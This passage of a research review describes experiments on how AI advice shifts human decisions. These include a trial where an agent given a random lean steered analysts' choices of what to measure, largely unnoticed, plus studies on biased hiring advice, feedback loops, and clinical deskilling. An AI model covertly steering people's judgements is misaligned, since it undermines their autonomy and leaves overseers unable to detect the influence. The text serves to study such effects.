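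For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of the two options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned option, without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence favoured the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report on the trial, gives the figure for each decision: 92 per cent for the outcome, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison and 81 for the coverage. If the four decisions were independent, about 55 per cent of the analysts would have produced exactly the analysis the coin flips had selected, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

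Some analysts may have had no preference and taken the option on offer. The trial can partly separate them from analysts who changed their minds, because some expressed a view before the agent made its case. These analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent then favoured the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it favoured the same one. A coin flip determined whether the agent agreed with them, so the agent's lean must have caused the difference.

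The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and statistically unclear. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent of those whose agent favoured ending it. In the analysis the researchers registered in advance, the agent's lean shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this was a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. A simpler calculation that ignored the analysts' characteristics gave p = 0.037, also one-tailed.

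By that stage, the analysts had their own estimate and the board's threshold to compare it with. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers think this is why the agent's opinion mattered less. But the agent had already influenced the estimate, and that can settle the recommendation. Suppose, for example, that the advisory service raises the yield per hectare by 6 per cent, but farms spend 4 per cent more on labour and fertiliser. Yield relative to costs then rises by only about 2 per cent. If the board's threshold lies between 2 and 6 per cent, the programme passes when the analyst measures yield per hectare but fails when the analyst measures yield relative to costs. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more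 common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

### What the analysts thought had happened

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts' decisions about as much as the decisions of those who gave it the leading role. When the researchers asked for reasons, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

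An analyst who repeated the agent's argument might have weighed it and agreed, since the agent's arguments were honest and its options defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or simply deferred to the agent. Either way, a manager who read the analysts' explanations would usually have found a sound argument in an expert's words and no sign that it came from the agent.

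Other experiments suggest that an argument's content only partly explains its influence on people. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes two studies by Naaman's group, involving more than 2,500 people in total. In one, participants wrote a short essay for or against standardised testing in schools. Some saw automatic text suggestions that favoured testing, and their attitudes moved in that direction. Attitudes moved less among participants who instead saw a list of arguments for testing that AI had generated beforehand.

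The agent also seems to have been useful. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 11 further analysts did the farm task without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with the agent. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the difference may have little to do with the agent. If the agent did prevent methodological errors, someone who reviewed the work only for such errors would have judged its influence wholly beneficial.

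The researchers gave the agent strong preferences to measure their effect. In ordinary use, a model may present both options or have no strong preference, so its influence would probably be weaker. They also didn't compare the agent with an equally persuasive human colleague, so the trial can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

### Why choices without a right answer affect goals

The farm trial can't distinguish overreliance from underreliance, because neither option was the right answer. Asthma is the wrong diagnosis for a patient with heart failure, but the better measure of yield depends on what the cooperative wants. Members who care about their incomes have reason to prefer yield relative to costs, and members who want to produce as much food as possible on the same land have reason to prefer yield per hectare.

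An agent that influences the choice of what to measure also influences what counts as success. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), an article about the trial, describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure. The trial suggests that this division is less clear. An expert can make the decision, remember making it and feel that it was theirs, even when a coin flip largely determined the result.

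This kind of influence is harder to correct than a wrong diagnosis. An ultrasound scan could eventually reveal the clinic's 20 patients with unrecognised heart failure, but no later observation would show that the cooperative had measured the wrong thing. If it extended the programme because yield per hectare had risen, the next year's yields could make the programme look successful even if members were earning less. Someone would have to ask the members what they had originally wanted, preferably before anyone had seen the agent's advice.

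Random assignment made the influence visible in this trial because different analysts had agents with opposite leans. In ordinary use, many teams may consult models that lean the same way. If 50 teams followed such a lean as often as these analysts did, about 43 would choose the same measure. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus. A reader who treated the 43 reports as independent expert opinions would be committing correlation neglect, and training a later model on them could make it even more likely to recommend that measure. The trial did not test the effect of retraining, since each analyst completed one analysis and nobody retrained the agent.

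### Hiring with a racially biased model

A choice may also look harmless in each case and cause harm only when people repeat it. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), more than 500 people selected the best candidates for one of 16 occupations. Some worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from one of three simulated AI systems. One system favored candidates whose race fit common stereotypes about who does which job, another favored candidates whose race went against those stereotypes, and the third chose at random among equally qualified candidates.

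Without AI, people selected mostly white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7 per cent. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, people selected mostly white candidates 90.4 per cent of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates instead, they selected mostly non-white candidates 90.7 per cent of the time.

The near-perfect symmetry suggests that people were following the recommendations more than any stereotype of their own. If they had already preferred white candidates for these jobs, they would probably have resisted the system that favoured non-white candidates more than the other, but they did not. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that laws requiring a person to take part in important decisions do not protect people enough from biased AI.

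A manager who checked a single shortlist might find nothing wrong with it, because a qualified white candidate is a good choice. The bias appears only across many shortlists, and a firm could detect it by comparing them with choices that people made without the AI. If the firm trained its next model on the recorded choices, about nine in ten of the human-approved selections in the training data would match the previous model's racial preference. The experiment did not include this retraining, and its participants had no continuing responsibility for the people they hired.

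### What stated trust predicts

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who distrust AI are less influenced by its advice in a series of investment experiments in 2026. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, more than 1,250 people took part. They first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their decision. The researchers measured influence by how far people moved from their initial decision.

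The AI's advice influenced participants as much as the human advice did. The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may prefer watching a video but remember more from reading a text. Liking a source and learning from it have different causes. HeadTopics' *投資の助言、「AIより人から聞きたい」が多数 でも「受け入れる度合い」は同じ* reports the researchers' warning that dislike alone will not protect people if the AI's advice is false or works against their interests.

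*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants and real incentives. People followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They did not foresee how they would react to the AI's recommendations.

Stated preference therefore seems to predict whom people consult better than it predicts what they do with the advice. This could still protect people somewhat, since someone who never asks a chatbot can't follow its advice. The protection disappears when software shows AI suggestions by default, as search engines increasingly do. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the advice appeared automatically, people without money at stake declined only 1 per cent of the questions.

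Other evidence suggests that attitudes do matter. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Participants saw guidance that supposedly came from either people or an AI. It was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Among those who believed it came from people, trust in humans made no difference to accuracy.

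These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The City St George's researchers compared the average influence of AI and human advisers, and the averages could be equal even if AI had less influence on the people who disliked it most. Pearson and colleagues compared people who received the same kind of guidance but held different attitudes. The earlier correlation between questionnaire scores and following advice also came from this second kind of comparison. 凤凰网 reports that in the farm trial, neither trust in AI nor experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with only 50 analysts, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would usually not be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

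Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a specific reason for suspicion, as distinct from a general dislike of AI, weakens a chatbot's influence. The experiment used two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other, and had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

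## Experiments over repeated decisions

Most of the experiments so far measured how advice affects the decision a person is making at the time. Others follow the user path over many decisions, either by tracking people's first answers or by removing the advice and checking whether its effects remain.

### A model that enlarged a small human bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested several parts of a feedback loop in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so they knew the right answer for each set, which was "more sad" for half of them. Participants answered "more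 sad" 53 per cent of the time. This small bias shrank during the experiment, with "more sad" answers falling from 57 per cent in the first block of trials to 52 per cent in the rest.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new sets, half of which were more sad, it classified 65 per cent as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. When they trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, its bias was only 1 point.

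The likely reason is that people's answers were noisy. They were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to their answers. The model could therefore reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer, as in the earlier example of the photographs tagged as nurses. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the model on two artificial sets of labels, both 53 per cent "more sad". The model's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every set of faces as more sad when the labels were otherwise random.

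The model trained on people's answers was correct 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people themselves. But nearly three-quarters of its errors were happy sets classified as sad, compared with just over half of the people's errors.

### How the bias reached new users

Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 trials and then with the model for 300. In each trial with the model, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 33 per cent of the time.

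The change in participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's output for each set of faces, is more important for a feedback loop. In these answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time when working alone, 50.7 per cent in the first block with the model and 61.4 per cent in the last. They had learned the model's tendency and were applying it to faces before receiving advice on them.

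To test whether people would pass on a bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with 50 people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the original group. The researchers misled two further groups about whether the answers they saw came from an AI or a person. The last column of the table shows the percentage-point rise in "more sad" first answers from trials done alone to trials done with a partner.

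| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when answers differed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 (could be chance) |

Participants switched almost three times as often when they thought another person's answers came from an AI. Both the partner's label and the real source of the answers affected how much the bias in participants' first answers grew over time. The human partners' answers were much less biased than the model's, so the comparison with human partners doesn't show that people would resist an equally strong human bias.

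The researchers trained one model on people's answers and then had other people work with it. The people who worked with the model gave 15,000 first answers, three times as many as the researchers had used to train it, but the paper describes no second model trained on them. By the last block, those answers had a bias of 11 points, so a second model might have been more biased than the first, depending on how noisy the new answers were. The "snowball effect" in the paper's abstract is therefore a prediction about further rounds that the researchers did not run.

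### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage. Another overestimated it by about 25 points on average. The remaining one made errors of about the same size but in both directions.

Participants gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. With the biased algorithm, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. Their average error barely changed, from 15.0 points alone to 14.7 with the algorithm, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the shift. The noisy algorithm caused no significant bias. With the accurate algorithm, the average error fell to 13.5 points.

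Both effects grew with exposure. In follow-up experiments, each with 50 people and five blocks of trials, bias rose by about 1 point per block with the biased algorithm, and error fell by about 0.8 points per block with the accurate one. The same process that spreads a model's errors can therefore improve people's judgement if the model is right. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two influences were about equal when Glickman and Sharot put the changes in bias and accuracy on a common scale.

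The researchers also tested a commercial-scale system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Fifty people chose which of six faces, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28 to 27 per cent. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, because the images were labelled "financial managers" and the question that followed was about the same job. Still, the images contained no advice, and people saw them for only a second and a half at a time.

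### Errors that people kept making without the AI

Glickman and Sharot left open how long the bias lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the AI and observed what people did next. Their participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, samples with more dark cells were diseased and those with more light cells were healthy. The AI classified every kind of sample correctly except those with 40 per cent dark cells, which it always misclassified.

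People who worked without AI seldom misclassified these samples. The table shows the percentage they got wrong in the two experiments that had a second phase.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI | 35 | 18 |
| No AI in either phase | 6 | 5 |
| AI, then no AI (later experiment) | 37 | 33 |
| No AI, then AI (later experiment) | 7 | 37 |

In one experiment, removing the AI halved the errors, but they were still more than three times as common as in the group that had never used it. In the later experiment, removing it hardly reduced the errors. People who had first practised alone and classified these samples almost perfectly still made as many errors as anyone else once the AI's advice appeared.

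One explanation is that people had stopped examining the samples and needed time to start again. Vicente and Matute think people had also learned a new rule from the AI. The researchers tested this with samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never given advice on. In the later experiment, people who had used the AI classified 74 per cent of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 53 per cent among people who had not. Being slow to start paying attention again would not explain why their answers leaned so consistently in that direction.

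In the later experiment, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. People evidently find it easier to notice that a system is sometimes wrong than to work out which of their own judgements it has changed.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the phase without AI came immediately after the phase with it. Their participants were students and online volunteers with no experience of the task, so they had less reason than a pathologist to trust their own judgment. Something similar may still happen in practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

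### Bias in a chain of people

Glickman and Sharot found almost no growth in bias when people worked with other people, but their human chain was short. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) used much longer chains in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*. They studied people linked by software, as on social media, rather than people with an AI adviser, but the experiment is relevant because each group's judgements became the next group's information.

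Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for a second and judged which colour was more common. Everyone earned a bonus for a correct answer. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This extra payment should not have affected a rational person's judgement, but people tend to see what they would like to be true. Each network consisted of eight waves of eight people. In some networks, people worked alone. In others, they saw how many of the eight people in the previous wave had chosen the majority answer. The experiment included ten networks of each kind and 2,400 people in total.

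Among people with a favoured colour, those who worked alone chose it 56.2 per cent of the time, and those who saw earlier judgements chose it 61.8 per cent of the time. Those who saw earlier judgements were also more accurate, at 64.6 per cent compared with 60.8 per cent. Half of the displays had more dots of the favoured colour, and these figures imply that the gain came entirely from those displays, where accuracy was about 76 per cent with earlier judgements and 67 per cent without. On the other displays, accuracy was slightly lower with earlier judgements, at about 53 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

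| | Working alone | Seeing earlier judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the favoured colour was more common | 67% | 76% |
| Correct when the other colour was more common | 55% | 53% |

Sharing judgements helped people only when the truth was what they wanted to see.

Hardy and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which people treat earlier judgements as evidence without correcting for the bias behind them. Noise may be one reason the result differs from that of Glickman and Sharot's human chain. A count such as "six of eight" varies less than a single person's answer, and Glickman and Sharot argue that people learn an AI's bias quickly because its answers are more consistent than a person's. The payments also gave every wave a new reason to be biased.

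To reduce the effect, Hardy and colleagues changed which judgements people saw. They estimated each person's bias from their answers, then gave each judgement a weight equal to its probability in a broader population divided by its probability for that person. Suppose people with a bias towards green would call a display green 70 per cent of the time, and the broader population would do so 50 per cent of the time. A "green" judgement then gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and a "blue" one gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. If six of eight people chose green, the weighted share of green is 56 per cent instead of 75. The software uses these weights to draw a new sample of eight judgements, so the next wave sees an average of 4.5 votes for green instead of six.

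In two large experiments, this resampling reduced the amplification of bias and kept the benefits of sharing. It can be done without knowing the right answer, but it requires a broader population whose biases differ from those of the network. In the invented clinic, where all the doctors miss the same 20 patients, reweighting their opinions would not reveal any of the missed diagnoses.

### Less effort after help from an accurate AI

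*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in which an accurate AI made people worse at a task, the opposite of what the dot experiment suggested. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of fraction problems or reading questions. The assistant had the correct solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table gives the percentages of the final three problems that people solved and skipped.

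| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 earlier problems, but people with the assistant could meet this requirement by asking it for the answers. Together with an attention check, the rule excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. The repeat experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the assistant was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The evidence that performance got worse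 is therefore stronger than the evidence that people gave up more, which comes mainly from the reading experiment.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had performed similarly in the initial test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

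This might also explain why accurate AI helped in one set of experiments and did harm in the other. Glickman and Sharot's participants had to make their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so each trial gave them practice and a correction. Liu and colleagues' participants could get the answer without trying. No experiment here compared the two arrangements on the same task, but a hospital or a software designer can choose whether people see the case or the advice first.

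Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder and they become more likely to ask for help again. If so, the loop could work by changing how much effort people are willing to make, even when the AI makes no mistakes. This would also undermine the assumption in Sühr and colleagues' model that people respond to a given quality of advice in the same way in every round. But each session lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so the experiments do not show whether the effect builds up or wears off.

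### How people revise their opinion of an AI

People could protect themselves from bad advice by learning how often an AI is right and adjusting their reliance. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how well people learn this under favourable conditions. It reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. In every trial, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

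The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner, who treats a starting opinion as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70 per cent and holds it as firmly as if they had seen the AI get seven out of ten answers right. Their estimate should fall to 7/11, or 64 per cent, if the AI's next answer is wrong, and rise to 8/11, or 73 per cent, if it is right.

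On average, participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as an ideal learner's. In 67 per cent of trials, the estimate did not change at all. When it did change, it moved about as far as the ideal learner's, although this comparison leaves out the trials in which people underreacted by not changing their estimate. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them, and somewhat more likely to do so after an AI error than after an equally surprising success.

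Someone may have learned something even if their estimate didn't change. Many people may not bother to move a slider by 3 points, and an ideal learner's adjustments get smaller as evidence builds up. But small adjustments should eventually add up, and some participants never changed an estimate in 30 trials. Their average error was about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task, while the average error among the others fell from about 31 points to 21.

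The analysis provides less evidence about reliance. Participants changed their estimates after 30 per cent of the trials in which they had used the AI's answer and 33 per cent of those in which they had not. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether a changed estimate led people to use the AI more or less the next time. Participants also learned the correct answer within seconds of every decision, whereas doctors in the invented clinic never learn it and so would have much less reason to revise their opinion of the model.

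### How much of a loop each experiment ran

The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Rounds | Did people learn the true answer? | Retrained? | Did the effect outlast the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | 300 advised judgements per person | No | No | First answers shifted, but nobody tested people after the AI was gone |
| Glickman and Sharot, dots | 30 trials per algorithm, or five blocks with one | Only through the accurate algorithm | No, fixed algorithms | As above |
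| Glickman and Sharot, images | 100 viewings | No | No | Yes, immediately afterwards |
| Vicente and Matute | 40 or 60 advised judgements | No, but they could see it in the sample | No, fixed advice | Yes, immediately afterwards |
| Hardy and colleagues | Eight waves of people | Only at the end | No AI adviser | Passed to the next wave |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 to 12 problems with AI | Yes, after wrong fraction answers | No | Yes, immediately afterwards |
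| Biswas and colleagues | 30 trials | Yes, after every trial | No | Not tested |

None of these experiments trained a new model on decisions that an earlier model had changed. Hardy and colleagues ran the most rounds in which one group's output became the next group's input, and in the resampling experiments their software re-estimated people's biases at each wave. Glickman and Sharot used a model that learned from people and then influenced others, but only for one round.

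Combining the two designs would test a whole loop. Researchers could train a model on one wave of participants' answers, give its advice to the next wave, and train a new model on their decisions. If some chains also received correct answers for a random sample of cases, the experiment would show how many correct answers it takes to stop the drift. With tasks as simple as judging faces or dots, the researchers would know the right answer in every case, even if the participants and models got it wrong.

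## Studies of AI advice in hospitals, courts and child protection

Field studies observe people under pressures that are mostly absent from laboratory experiments. A participant who judges dots or faces for an hour risks very little by following a machine, whereas a judge who releases a defendant may later read about the consequences in a newspaper, and a doctor may use the same software for years. Field studies can also record outcomes that take months to appear, and they show whether people use the advice when no experimenter has asked them to.

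The drawback of these studies is that researchers have less control over what they compare. If a hospital introduces an AI system in January and its doctors find less disease in February, the software may have made them careless, or fewer of their patients may have been ill. Hospitals that buy AI also differ from those that don't. Random assignment removes such differences on average, but in a study of feedback loops it matters what the researchers assign. If every doctor examines some randomly chosen patients with AI and the rest without it, the study can compare the two kinds of examination fairly. But it cannot show whether using the AI has changed how the doctors work without it, because the same doctors examine both groups.

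### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

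Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

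| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. If the AI caused the drop, this is deskilling, in which people lose a skill they have handed over to a machine.

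The doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before they started using it, although that difference could be due to chance. Comparing only the last two rows of the table would make the AI appear to improve detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

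The same three figures could also appear if fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Suppose the doctors always find an adenoma in 80 per cent of the patients who have one. If the share of patients with adenomas drops from 35.5 to 28 per cent, the detection rate drops from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent without any loss of skill. The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity at the centres, which took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

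The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients do not explain the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age to explain the fall. The median age dropped only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which would tend to raise the rate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

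Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, and a rate that is high partly by luck tends to fall later. This may explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but not why they fell at all four, unless rates happened to be unusually high at every centre in the autumn of 2021.

Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. If the doctors did start to miss more growths, they may have missed mainly the less dangerous ones, but there were too few advanced adenomas in the study to tell.

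Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths practise spotting less and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They do not consider this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

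### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

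| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, who most closely match those in Poland, the confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. That excludes an effect as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

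The Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish study tested doctors who still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Even if so, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would never have time to recover their skills. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

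In a Japanese study with an arrangement closer to the Polish one, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a high detection rate maintained it, and the others showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

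There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling through medical AI only in the Polish study. The case for deskilling in colonoscopy therefore depends on a single before-and-after comparison that nobody has yet reproduced.

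### Cancers that appear between mammograms

An adenoma detection rate is based only on the adenomas doctors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, got a better estimate of missed cancers by waiting for them to appear.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. If each mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, about 88 in 100 in the AI group had only one.

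The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. The AI does not determine whether these cancers are recorded, so a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed still counts if it is diagnosed within two years, whereas the invented clinic has no comparable way to record missed cases.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, give the results.

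| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, or 12 per cent fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the result just met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and large ones (38 against 48).

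Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer cancers appearing between screenings. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is about 76 more, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused any harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many were of each kind.

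Even so, MASAI is good evidence that AI advice did not lead radiologists away from the purpose of screening over one round. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had been no more accurate on average with AI predictions than without them. The AI had a different role in MASAI, where it also decided which examinations a second radiologist would read.

The trial did not test whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, any deskilling would have affected the control group too, and the trial would have overstated the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials have this problem. A Swedish clinic that adopted the system could still monitor its interval cancers if it kept linking them to the original mammograms.

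### Sentencing in Virginia

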